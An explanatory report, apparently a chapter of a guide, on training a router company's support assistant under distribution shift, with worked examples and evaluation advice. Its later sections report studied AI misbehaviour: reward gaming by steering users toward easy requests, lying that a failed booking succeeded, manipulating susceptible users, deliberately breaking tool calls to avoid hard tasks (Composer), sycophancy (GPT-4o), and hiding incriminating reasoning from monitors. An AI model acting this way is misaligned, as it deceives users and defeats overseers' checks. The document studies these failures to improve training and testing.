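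Mislabelled comparisons are a danger because the algorithm gives the most weight to whatever has the highest loss. If the reward model assigns 95 per cent probability to the right preference, a correctly labelled pair has a loss of about 0.05, and the same pair with its labels swapped has a loss of 3.0. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, 40 per cent of batches of ten and 96 per cent of batches of 64 contain at least one error. With $\rho=0.2$, a single error could receive more than a fifth of the weight in the larger batch. Mandal and colleagues don't report how much harm this does, but the risk follows from how the weights work, and it may partly explain the damage at large $\rho$.

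Other researchers instead treat a comparison that fits badly as a possible error. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) describes a method that models wrong labels as rare outliers while it learns the reward. The company can't tell from a high loss alone whether it has found a neglected type of customer or a careless annotator, so someone has to read the examples.

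Robust PPO can also upweight the wrong prompts when the reward is learned, because it selects for the lowest raw scores, and these include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If a batch contains a good refusal of a refund request, scoring −4, and nine diagnoses scoring around 1, setting $\rho=0.2$ would triple the refund request's normal weight. The company could remove the constant by subtracting the starting model's average score on the same prompt from each score, but it would have to test whether this works.

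Sahu and Wells avoid the constant by training on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Their method is mainly meant for cases where users' preferences differ from the annotators', such as when a new group of customers cares more about speed than politeness. They report that it outperformed earlier robust and ordinary methods on mixtures of preferences not seen in training.

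None of these algorithms can add weight to prompts that the dataset doesn't contain. For example, robust training would not have filled the gap in Anthropic's chat-only safety data, because that data included hardly any examples with tools.

### Choosing a method for the support assistant

If staff can write good answers to the kinds of message the company expects, SFT is the sensible place to start. The answers should include some reasoning for difficult faults, and the standing instructions should vary. The company should judge the result after several passes through the data. If it already has an assistant trained with reinforcement learning, that assistant's checked answers may be the best demonstrations.

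Reinforcement learning is a better option when the reward is reliable on unfamiliar messages. A program that checks the refund amount against the policy will work for next year's customers as well as this year's. For a learned reward, the company should collect a few hundred comparisons on messages from its trial and measure how often the reward model agrees with staff. If accuracy is close to its level on the archive, as it was for Reddit and news summaries, PPO or GRPO after brief SFT is a reasonable choice. If accuracy is much lower, the company should label new comparisons first, because more optimisation may only teach the assistant to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

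Best-of-16 sampling is a useful middle option. It leaves the assistant's parameters unchanged and can be switched off immediately, but generating each reply takes 16 times as much compute, and the result can't be better than the best of the 16 samples.

The right method also depends on the kind of shift. When customers mostly ask for things the original model could already do, the company should protect those abilities by training the assistant on its own fresh answers, using either reinforcement learning or rejection sampling. When they ask about a new router, the company needs new demonstrations or documents. When only the mix of requests changes, and the company can estimate the new mix from a trial, reweighting its prompts should be enough. When the future mix is unknown, robust training is worth trying with a small $\rho$, and staff should read the examples that receive the most weight.

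## When the model changes the inputs it later receives

Each of the assistant's replies becomes part of the next prompt and influences what the customer writes next and whether she writes again. Reweighting prompts to match a trial does not account for this auto-induced distribution shift, because it assumes that customers will send the same messages however the assistant replies. The shift can cause two separate problems. The assistant may respond badly in situations it creates because it was not trained on them, even if training did not reward it for creating them. Or training may reward the assistant for bringing about messages that are easy to answer. Training the assistant on its own conversations helps with the first problem, but if the reward covers the whole conversation, it can also teach the assistant to steer customers toward easy messages.

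### Exposure bias

During SFT, a model predicts each word of a demonstration from the correct words before it. In use, the model predicts each word from words it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained only to continue good text gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *Why do we need RLHF*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares this with self-driving cars that learn by copying a human. The car drifts a little, gets a view of the road that the human driver never saw, and drifts further.

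The post cites a classic result that errors can grow with the square of a task's length. A simple case shows why. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is on familiar ground and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big]\approx\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

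The approximation holds when $\epsilon T$ is small. If the model recovers after each mistake, the expected number of wrong steps is only $\epsilon T$. With a 2 per cent error rate, a 10-step task has on average about 1.0 wrong steps without recovery and 0.2 with it. For a 20-step task, the averages are 3.7 and 0.4.

The standard remedy in robotics is to let the learner act, collect the situations it gets into, and have an expert label the right action in each. On-policy reinforcement learning is similar because the model trains on text it has just written. Much of the benefit of RLHF may come from this, according to the post, though that is speculation. The worst case is probably too pessimistic for language models, since they can sometimes correct themselves.

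The same mismatch occurs between turns. In the router company's archive, staff wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so an assistant trained to write the last reply learns to continue from competent replies. After release, it has to continue from its own. If its first reply assumed the wrong router, the archive probably contained no examples of how to correct that mistake.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, tested how much this matters, using a learned reward and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversation histories either from a dataset or from its own conversations with the simulated user. They also varied whether it learned only from the last reply or from a reply at any turn, scored by how the whole conversation turned out. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the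 trained model to the untrained one.

| Histories | Replies trained | Win rate at fifth turn | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | Last only | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| From the dataset | Any turn | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| The model's own | Last only | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The model's own | Any turn | 58.6% | 56.6% |

When only the last reply was trained, switching from the dataset's histories to the model's own raised the fifth-turn win rate by 9.4 points. Each win rate comes from 500 test conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap, though it could easily explain the 0.8 points between the last two rows. On the opening turn, which has no history, training the last reply on the dataset's histories did best, at 60.0 per cent. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that the other methods help by preparing the model for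 its own conversations.

### A summariser that reads its own summaries

Unfamiliar inputs can also build up within one long task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) finetuned GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. For later passages, it also read its summaries of earlier ones. If it confused two characters in chapter two, the mistake could spread to its summaries of later chapters and into the final summary.

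The reward came from human comparisons of pairs of summaries. Each round of training used inputs written by an existing model. The newly trained model wrote different summaries, and these became its higher-level inputs when it summarized a book by itself, so those inputs were always unlike the ones it had trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distribution shift and say that it was more severe later in a book and especially at higher levels.

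They did not systematically measure the severity. They report only that more training on the original passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. Better inputs apparently outweighed whatever harm the unfamiliarity did, but we can't infer the size of that harm from this result.

Because later inputs depend on earlier outputs, Wu and colleagues first trained the model to summarize the opening passages of each book, typically 10 to 13. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the task of combining them, and they moved on to whole books when they judged the model good enough. This order also kept labellers from spending time on later tasks while the inputs to those tasks were still poor.

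No reward passed from one task to another. The model therefore earned no extra reward for leaving out a confusing subplot to make the next summary easier to write. It also earned none for including a detail that mattered later, such as a key on a mantelpiece that solves the murder 200 pages on, unless the labeller comparing the passage summaries valued it.

### A reward for easier follow-ups

A small example shows how passing reward between turns can change what the assistant learns. Suppose a customer reports that her connection keeps dropping, and the assistant can give reply A or reply B. After A, she sends a hard follow-up half the time. After B, she sends one only one time in ten. The assistant's next reply scores 0.9 if the follow-up is easy and 0.3 if it is hard, so the average final-turn reward is

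$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.60\quad\text{after A,}\qquad 0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=0.84\quad\text{after B.}$$

If the company trains on a fixed set of prompts and scores each reply separately, this difference has no effect, because no reply can make hard prompts less common.

The difference matters once the final score also counts towards the opening reply. If the assistant chooses B with probability $q$, the average final reward is $0.60+0.24q$, and a policy-gradient method will raise $q$. Suppose GRPO samples eight conversations from the same opening message. Four use A, and two of these get hard follow-ups. The other four use B, and none get hard follow-ups. GRPO gives each easy conversation a weight of about 0.58 and each hard one a weight of −1.73. The weights add up to 2.3 for B and −2.3 for A, although the assistant answers each type of message as well after A as after B.

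A reply's effect on the next turn can outweigh its own score. If opening reply A scores 0.8 and opening reply B scores 0.7, training on single replies favours A. But if the reward is the average over both turns, A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.77, so training favours B.

Supervised training can have the same effect, with no policy gradient. Suppose the company keeps only conversations with a final score above 0.5 and finetunes the assistant on every reply in them. Half of the conversations that start with A survive, compared with nine tenths of those that start with B. If the assistant begins by using each reply half the time, B's share of the kept conversations is

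$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5}\approx64\%.$$

If the assistant learns to match the kept conversations and the company repeats the process, B's share rises to 76 per cent after two rounds and 85 per cent after three, because the filter multiplies the odds of B by 1.8 each time. The filter also deletes every hard follow-up, so the assistant is never trained to answer the messages it is learning to avoid.

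Comparing replies to the same conversation history, as GRPO does for a single prompt, removes this pressure from the final turn. A reply to a hard follow-up that scores 0.4 then counts as good if the other replies to that history average 0.3, even if replies in easy conversations score 0.9. In supervised training, keeping the best reply to each history, as RAFT does, would also keep the hard messages in the data.

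A and B already answer the same opening message, so comparing them by the final score preserves all of B's advantage. To remove that advantage, the company has to score the opening reply without counting what happens later. Gao and colleagues compare two replies to the same history, but they deliberately continue both conversations to the end before scoring them, so their method can still reward steering. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares turns that start from the same state, but then adds the result to GRPO's score for the whole conversation, so the incentive to steer remains.

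### When steering is useful

Removing the incentive altogether would be a mistake if B is a good clarifying question, such as which router the customer has. Her answer could make a vague complaint easy to diagnose, but training on single replies may score the question badly because it doesn't fix anything yet. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses human comparisons of entire conversations because the effect of one reply may not be apparent until later.

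B might also be a brush-off that tells the customer to restart the router and write back next week. She might reply "OK, thanks", which is very easy to answer. The probabilities and scores in the example could be identical in both cases, so no algorithm could use those scores to distinguish them. The company needs a measure tied to the original request, such as whether the connection was still dropping a week later.

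Some of the benefit of whole-conversation training remains when the model can't steer the user. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues took all the user's questions from existing conversations, so the model's replies could not change them. Training on any turn with the model's own histories still beat training on only the last turn, with a win rate of 82.8 per cent against 80.2 on one dataset and 79.6 against 73.4 on another. Earlier replies can improve later ones by leaving useful material in the history. A router company that fixed the customer's messages would get some of the benefit without giving the model an incentive to change them, but it would lose the benefit of clarifying questions because the customer couldn't answer them.

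### Krueger and colleagues' unit tests

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* and tested when training teaches a model to change its own inputs. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if training, however long, would not teach that behaviour more often than chance. For the router company, easier messages would always raise the average score, but the incentive to bring them about stays hidden when the assistant is trained on single replies to fixed prompts.

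They designed two very small tests. In the supervised one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error on the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes exactly zero on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting just above 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total is about 1.25. The developer wants good predictions, so a learner that makes its own task easier fails the test.

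The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting. Cooperating counts as a failure because it means giving up reward now to get a better situation later, which an algorithm with this setting should not do.

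Ordinary gradient descent and REINFORCE almost always passed, but they often failed when combined with population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still optimised only its current score, but the selection favoured learners that had improved their own future inputs. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without selection. When a learner cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so its value estimate for cooperation included the benefit of the good situation that the earlier move had produced.

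The company could recreate this problem even with an assistant trained only on single replies. Suppose it runs ten versions at once and each week replaces those with the lowest customer ratings with copies of those with the highest. This favours versions whose customers send easy messages, even though no training step rewarded a version for that. Choosing releases by live ratings has the same effect, though probably a weaker one because there are fewer versions to choose from.

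Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if a learner makes the next step easier, another learner benefits. The swapping reduced failures to nearly the normal level in both tests, although with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. The support company could approximate this remedy by assigning each new conversation to a random version, but a version could still benefit from steering within a conversation.

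Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of news recommendations. Users became more interested in the topics the system showed them, and they used the service more when those topics appealed to them and less when they didn't. Population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests more and changed the user base faster. After a few hundred steps, the users had typically all become one type. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into this simulation, so we can't use it to estimate how often real users would change. It does show that a remedy can work in simple tests but fail once users can also leave.

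### Training on simulated users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies language models trained on ratings from the people they talk to. The experiments started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the algorithm treated the top sixteenth of conversations as liked and the bottom sixteenth as disliked. It scored multi-turn conversations by their average rating, so later turns could raise or lower the score used for an earlier reply.

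The booking task resembles a refund request. A user wants to book a flight, for example, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, since a user who no longer wants the flight won't complain that the booking failed. For instance, it asked whether they were sure about visiting New York in that weather.

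In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as gambling. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead, and an early reply again produced a more favourable later input. The remaining tasks, on therapy and politics, lasted only one turn, so the model couldn't change a later message. It learned to encourage users' harmful wishes or agree with their extreme opinions because users rewarded it for doing so, which is a flaw in the reward rather than a shift in inputs.

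The therapy results are still a warning for companies that rely on averages. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background, and it gave them harmful advice and treated the others appropriately. In a variant with longer conversations and an even mix of users, the model started with the same information about both kinds, so it could only tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with the susceptible users and 20 per cent with the rest. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

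Finetuning only on the best-rated conversations, without a policy gradient or disliked examples, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. This supports the earlier calculation that supervised training can pick up the same incentive. The experiments provide much less evidence about long conversations. With up to ten turns, training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. Williams and colleagues think better algorithms would make manipulation more effective, but they haven't tested this.

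In 2026, several projects trained assistants on full conversations with simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses GRPO to compare complete conversations sampled in groups. The simulated user's parameters stay fixed during training, but its messages depend on the assistant's replies, so the assistant can still steer them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also uses GRPO and rewards the assistant with the average rating across turns. Assistants trained with its simulators had the highest average scores on a separate checklist of what a good answer should contain. This is some evidence that they learned more from the simulated users' ratings than how to please the simulator, although these assistants had only 1.5 billion parameters.

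Other results from the same year are less encouraging. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) averages a learned reward over all the replies in a conversation. The assistant still learned tricks that the reward model overrated, such as asking several questions at once. Many of these tricks also appeared when training used single replies, so training on conversations with a simulated user didn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

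An assistant can also exploit the simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares training with a very predictable simulated user and with a more varied one. The assistant trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards sooner, but its actual ability at the tasks declined as it adapted to that user's quirks. Training with the more varied user reduced this problem.

However, simulating difficult customers may not be enough to prepare an assistant for them. *Not Every User Says It All* kept the task and reward fixed but let only part of the user's answers reach the assistant. Assistants trained on these incomplete answers served such users no better than those trained on complete ones, whether all or only some of their training conversations were incomplete. An assistant can't learn to use information it never receives, and asking again recovered little of it. The router company should therefore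 vary its simulated customers, but it will still need real conversations to find out whether the training helped.

### Learning from live conversations

The controlled evidence that training can teach a language model to steer people comes from simulated users. Williams and colleagues say that repeating their experiments with real people would be costly and could be unethical. Their simulation also made some outcomes unrealistically common, such as the consistent failure of a booking tool. We therefore don't know how often real training produces this behaviour, how strong it becomes or how long it lasts.

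Much of the research on real conversations uses a fixed collection of them, so a newly trained model can't change the messages it will train on next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for example, trains on a fixed collection of users' conversations and their natural feedback, such as a follow-up that corrects the model. The paper reports clear improvements and proposes that a deployed model should keep learning from its own users, but it doesn't test this proposal.

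Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on live user interactions. It turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Training on real users avoids the errors of a simulated user. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of the company's post, users kept the assistant's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

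Composer also learned from the loop to avoid difficult work. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) explains that the training data originally excluded malformed outputs, so Composer received no penalty for breaking a tool call on a hard task and learned to do so deliberately. Because the reward penalised unwanted edits but not unwritten code, Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and it made far fewer edits.

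These incidents are the closest real-world match to the router company's problem, and they show that the concern isn't limited to simulations. But the evidence comes from a company's account of its own product and from secondary reports, without a controlled comparison. It is also clearer that the assistant avoided hard tasks than that it persuaded users to ask for something easier. The router company can learn from both incidents to record a failed tool call as a failure and to apply a small penalty to questions whose answers don't help.

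### How hard requests disappear from the data

Even without a reward for steering, retraining on recent conversations can gradually remove hard requests from the training data. Suppose 20 per cent of the requests the router company receives are hard. The assistant answers 90 per cent of easy requests correctly and 50 per cent of hard ones. Before each new round of training, 90 per cent of the customers with easy requests come back with similar ones, but only half of those with hard requests do. The rest phone the company or buy another router. If nobody new joins, the mix changes as follows.

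| Round | Hard share of messages | Accuracy on all messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 82.0% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 89.1% |

Accuracy rises by seven points, although the assistant hasn't improved on either kind of message. If the company builds each training set from the latest messages, its training prompts will match its deployment inputs almost perfectly. Comparing the two before release, as recommended, would not reveal the problem, because both lack messages from the customers who needed help with hard faults.

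In practice, the assistant would probably get worse at hard faults as it received fewer of them, which would drive those customers away faster. If the company also keeps only high-scoring conversations, it discards hard requests that customers are still sending, much as a single threshold across prompts removed the refund requests. Logging only completed tool calls would leave out even more of them.

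The company can prevent much of this by continuing to train on its original prompts. If they make up half of every training set and 20 per cent of them are hard, at least 10 per cent of the whole set will be hard, whatever customers send. Wu and colleagues similarly kept all their past demonstrations and comparisons when training on new ones. The original prompts will slowly become outdated, so the company should also save a random sample of new messages before applying any filter based on the assistant's replies or their scores.

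The router company can then deliberately add new failures. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a medication assistant with thousands of daily users, trained to ask about symptoms before recommending a medicine. Its developers periodically look for live cases that are ambiguous or that the assistant handled badly, and use them to update the system that writes the grading instructions. The router company could look for such cases among abandoned conversations and customers who phone soon after a chat. It shouldn't choose cases by customer ratings alone, because someone who was talked out of a refund may have given the conversation five stars.

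A fall in hard requests may also be good news, for instance if a software update has fixed the fault. To find out whether the assistant caused the fall, the company could keep a small random group of customers on an older, unchanged version of the assistant. If hard requests fall equally in both groups, the software update is a plausible explanation. If they fall much further among customers using the new version, the assistant is either solving their problems or discouraging them from asking. Staff should call a sample of those customers to ask whether their routers work.

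## Testing before and after release

A rising reward in training doesn't show that the assistant serves customers better. The company needs separate tests, and it should run them on the starting model as well as the finetuned one.

### Three sets of test prompts

Both models should answer held-out prompts from the archive, a random sample of messages from the trial, and deliberately shifted prompts. The held-out prompts resemble the training data, so they show whether finetuning worked at all. The trial messages show whether any improvement carries over to customers. The shifted prompts change something that stayed fixed in training. For example, the refund period might be 14 days instead of 30, or the customer might own a router released last month.

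The finetuned model's scores are hard to interpret without the starting model's. Suppose the finetuned model gets 85 per cent right on the archive and 70 per cent on the trial. If the starting model scored 75 and 68, finetuning helped on both, but by 10 points on the archive and only 2 on the trial. If it scored 75 on both, finetuning improved the archive score but made the assistant worse for customers.

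Near-copies of the test prompts in the training set would inflate the archive score. The company should keep each customer's messages entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and test on messages newer than the training data. In *Your ML model passed every test*, Pandey (2026) advises teams to ask before any release what fraction of the test examples nearly duplicate training examples.

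The company should report each result by task and by difficulty, with difficulty based on the starting model's pass rate for each prompt. Each prompt should stay in its original difficulty group. If the company relabelled prompts with the new model, a hard prompt that the assistant had learned to solve would move to the easy group, and the hard group's results would not show the improvement.

The comparison also needs fresh answers from the starting model. In the earlier example, the model failed all eight attempts on 329 fault reports, but its true pass rate on 129 of them was 10 per cent. Its original score on this group is zero because the reports were selected for having no successes. A second set of answers from the same model would score about 4 per cent, so without fresh answers the company would see an improvement even if finetuning had changed nothing.

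### What an average can hide

Single-attempt accuracy is the chance that one sampled answer is right, averaged over prompts. It is the closest measure of what customers get, but it can rise while the assistant gets worse at hard requests.

| Difficulty for the starting model | Share of messages | Starting model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 90% | 96% |
| Medium | 30% | 50% | 60% |
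| Hard | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| All messages | 100% | 71% | 76% |

A test of 500 messages would include only 50 hard ones. The fall from 20 to 8 per cent would then mean four correct answers instead of ten, which could be chance. The company should add hard messages until it has about 200, then weight each group by its real share of messages when calculating the average.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model gives $n$ answers to a prompt and $c$ are correct, the estimate is

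$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 45 per cent. If single-attempt accuracy rises while pass@k falls, as in the tests by Yue and colleagues, the assistant has probably lost some rare solutions. Later rounds of GRPO or rejection sampling would then have fewer correct answers to train on.

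The truncation rate, the share of answers cut off by the length limit, can distort both measures, as it did in Chaudhry's experiment. Suppose the starting model gets 74 per cent right with 2 per cent unfinished, and the finetuned model gets 70 per cent right with 12 per cent unfinished. If every unfinished answer would have been correct, the scores would be 76 and 82, and the order would reverse. The company should rerun the unfinished answers with a higher length limit. But if the released assistant will have the original limit, the company should count unfinished answers as failures, because customers will receive them.

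### Prompts or algorithm?

Suppose the company replaces its archive with a better mix of prompts, switches from rejection sampling to GRPO, and finds that accuracy on long fault reports has dropped from 60 to 52 per cent. To find the cause, it should train four versions of the assistant, one for each combination of old or new prompts and old or new algorithm, using the same starting model and reward. It can then compare versions that differ only in their prompts or only in their algorithm.

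| | Archive prompts | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 60% | 63% |
| GRPO | 61% | 52% |

Here only the combination of the two changes does damage, so the company would have approved both if it had tested each one only against the old setup. One possible cause is that the reward model is inaccurate on the new prompts, and GRPO may have learned to exploit its errors more thoroughly. The company can check this by asking staff to grade a sample of the answers that earned high rewards.

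The two algorithms should sample the same number of answers during training, and the company should spend equal effort tuning them. The company usually can't also match the number of parameter updates, so it should record that difference. Every version should give the same number of answers to each test prompt.

Each version needs more than one training run, because the random seed, which sets the order of the prompts and the answers the model samples, can change the result. If three GRPO runs on the archive score 57, 62 and 64, their average is 61 with a standard error of about 2. If the other versions vary as much, two averages must differ by roughly eight points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The nine-point gap between GRPO's scores on the two sets of prompts would be just large enough. Testing one trained model repeatedly can't replace the extra runs, because it measures only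 the noise in the test.

### Replaying conversations

Because an assistant's replies shape the customer's later messages, two assistants in live use soon face different prompts. To separate the quality of their answers from this difference in prompts, the company can take conversations from the trial, cut each one after a customer's message, and ask both assistants for the next reply. It then lets each assistant hold whole conversations of its own, and finally has each one answer the histories that the other produced.

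| Share of replies that staff accept | Old assistant's histories | New assistant's histories |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant replies | 70% | 79% |
| New assistant replies | 71% | 80% |

In live use, acceptance would rise from 70 to 80 per cent, but on identical histories the new assistant is only one point better. The other nine points come from easier messages. Checking whether the customers' routers worked would show whether the assistant's earlier replies had clarified their problems or just postponed them. If the new assistant instead scored well on the old histories and poorly on histories it helped produce, that would suggest it handles its own mistakes badly.

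Testers can easily collect whole conversations using simulated customers, but the results can overstate how well the assistant performs with people. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University study in which 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Support agents scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's.

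The article also describes a study of 2,790 real sales conversations. Real customers who didn't buy showed resistance in 25 per cent of their replies, but simulated ones did so in only 13.5 per cent. Telling the simulators that they could disengage reduced the overall bias to a fifth, but it also made them more resistant when playing customers who did buy. The router company should therefore use simulated customers mainly to find obvious failures.

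### The GPT-4o rollback

A trial with real users can also give misleading results. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

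The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers.

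Offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions in use, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was not fully independent of training, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both in the reward and to judge the test. If users rated flattery highly, flattery would have raised both the reward and the test results. A larger test with the same ratings would have had the same flaw.

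By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with deception or personality, even when user metrics look good. It also gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

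OpenAI didn't publish a controlled comparison, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The router company still shouldn't judge a release only by the ratings it trained on. It could write a separate test in which the reply that would please the customer is wrong. In one test case, a customer might insist that the firmware is faulty when the logs indicate a problem with the power supply.

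### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has since built a large-scale version of the replay test, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies forecasts the rate after release, and OpenAI can then check the forecast against real traffic.

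The researchers tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the simulation after the model's release. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
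| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using web search as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases. It compares the simulation with OpenAI's usual safety tests only for disallowed content. Those tests use prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the chosen prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the chosen prompts in 16.

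The simulation had more difficulty beating a much simpler forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but not better overall. When behaviour changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to catch these changes, but the calculator forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from distribution shift. They had GPT-5.4 respond to conversation histories from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, then compared both sets of results with real traffic. Changing the histories contributed less to the error than technical differences between the simulation and the live product. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring for an update to an existing assistant,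 but they warn against extending the result to a model with very different abilities or tools.

Real conversations also make the test harder to recognise, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified nearly 100 per cent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public dataset. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. The router company likewise shouldn't expect chat transcripts to predict how the assistant will use the refund tool.

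The company shouldn't let an unreleased assistant issue real refunds during a test, but it can simulate the tool's responses instead. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, it had another model imitate the tools' responses. Giving that model access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses made the simulation realistic enough that a separate model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent.

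The method's main limitation for conversations is that it generates only one new reply, so it can't detect a model that gradually steers users toward easier requests. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their experiments were preliminary and measured rates of misbehaviour. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If the router company replays 2,000 conversations and finds no wrongful refund, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670.

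The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about the same overall rate of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5, with a rise in sexual content from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. OpenAI ran both models through the same simulation, so errors common to both should largely cancel. But it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. The router company should keep an unchanged copy of its test so that it can check its own forecasts fairly.

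OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the checks relied on that reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour they missed.

### What to watch after release

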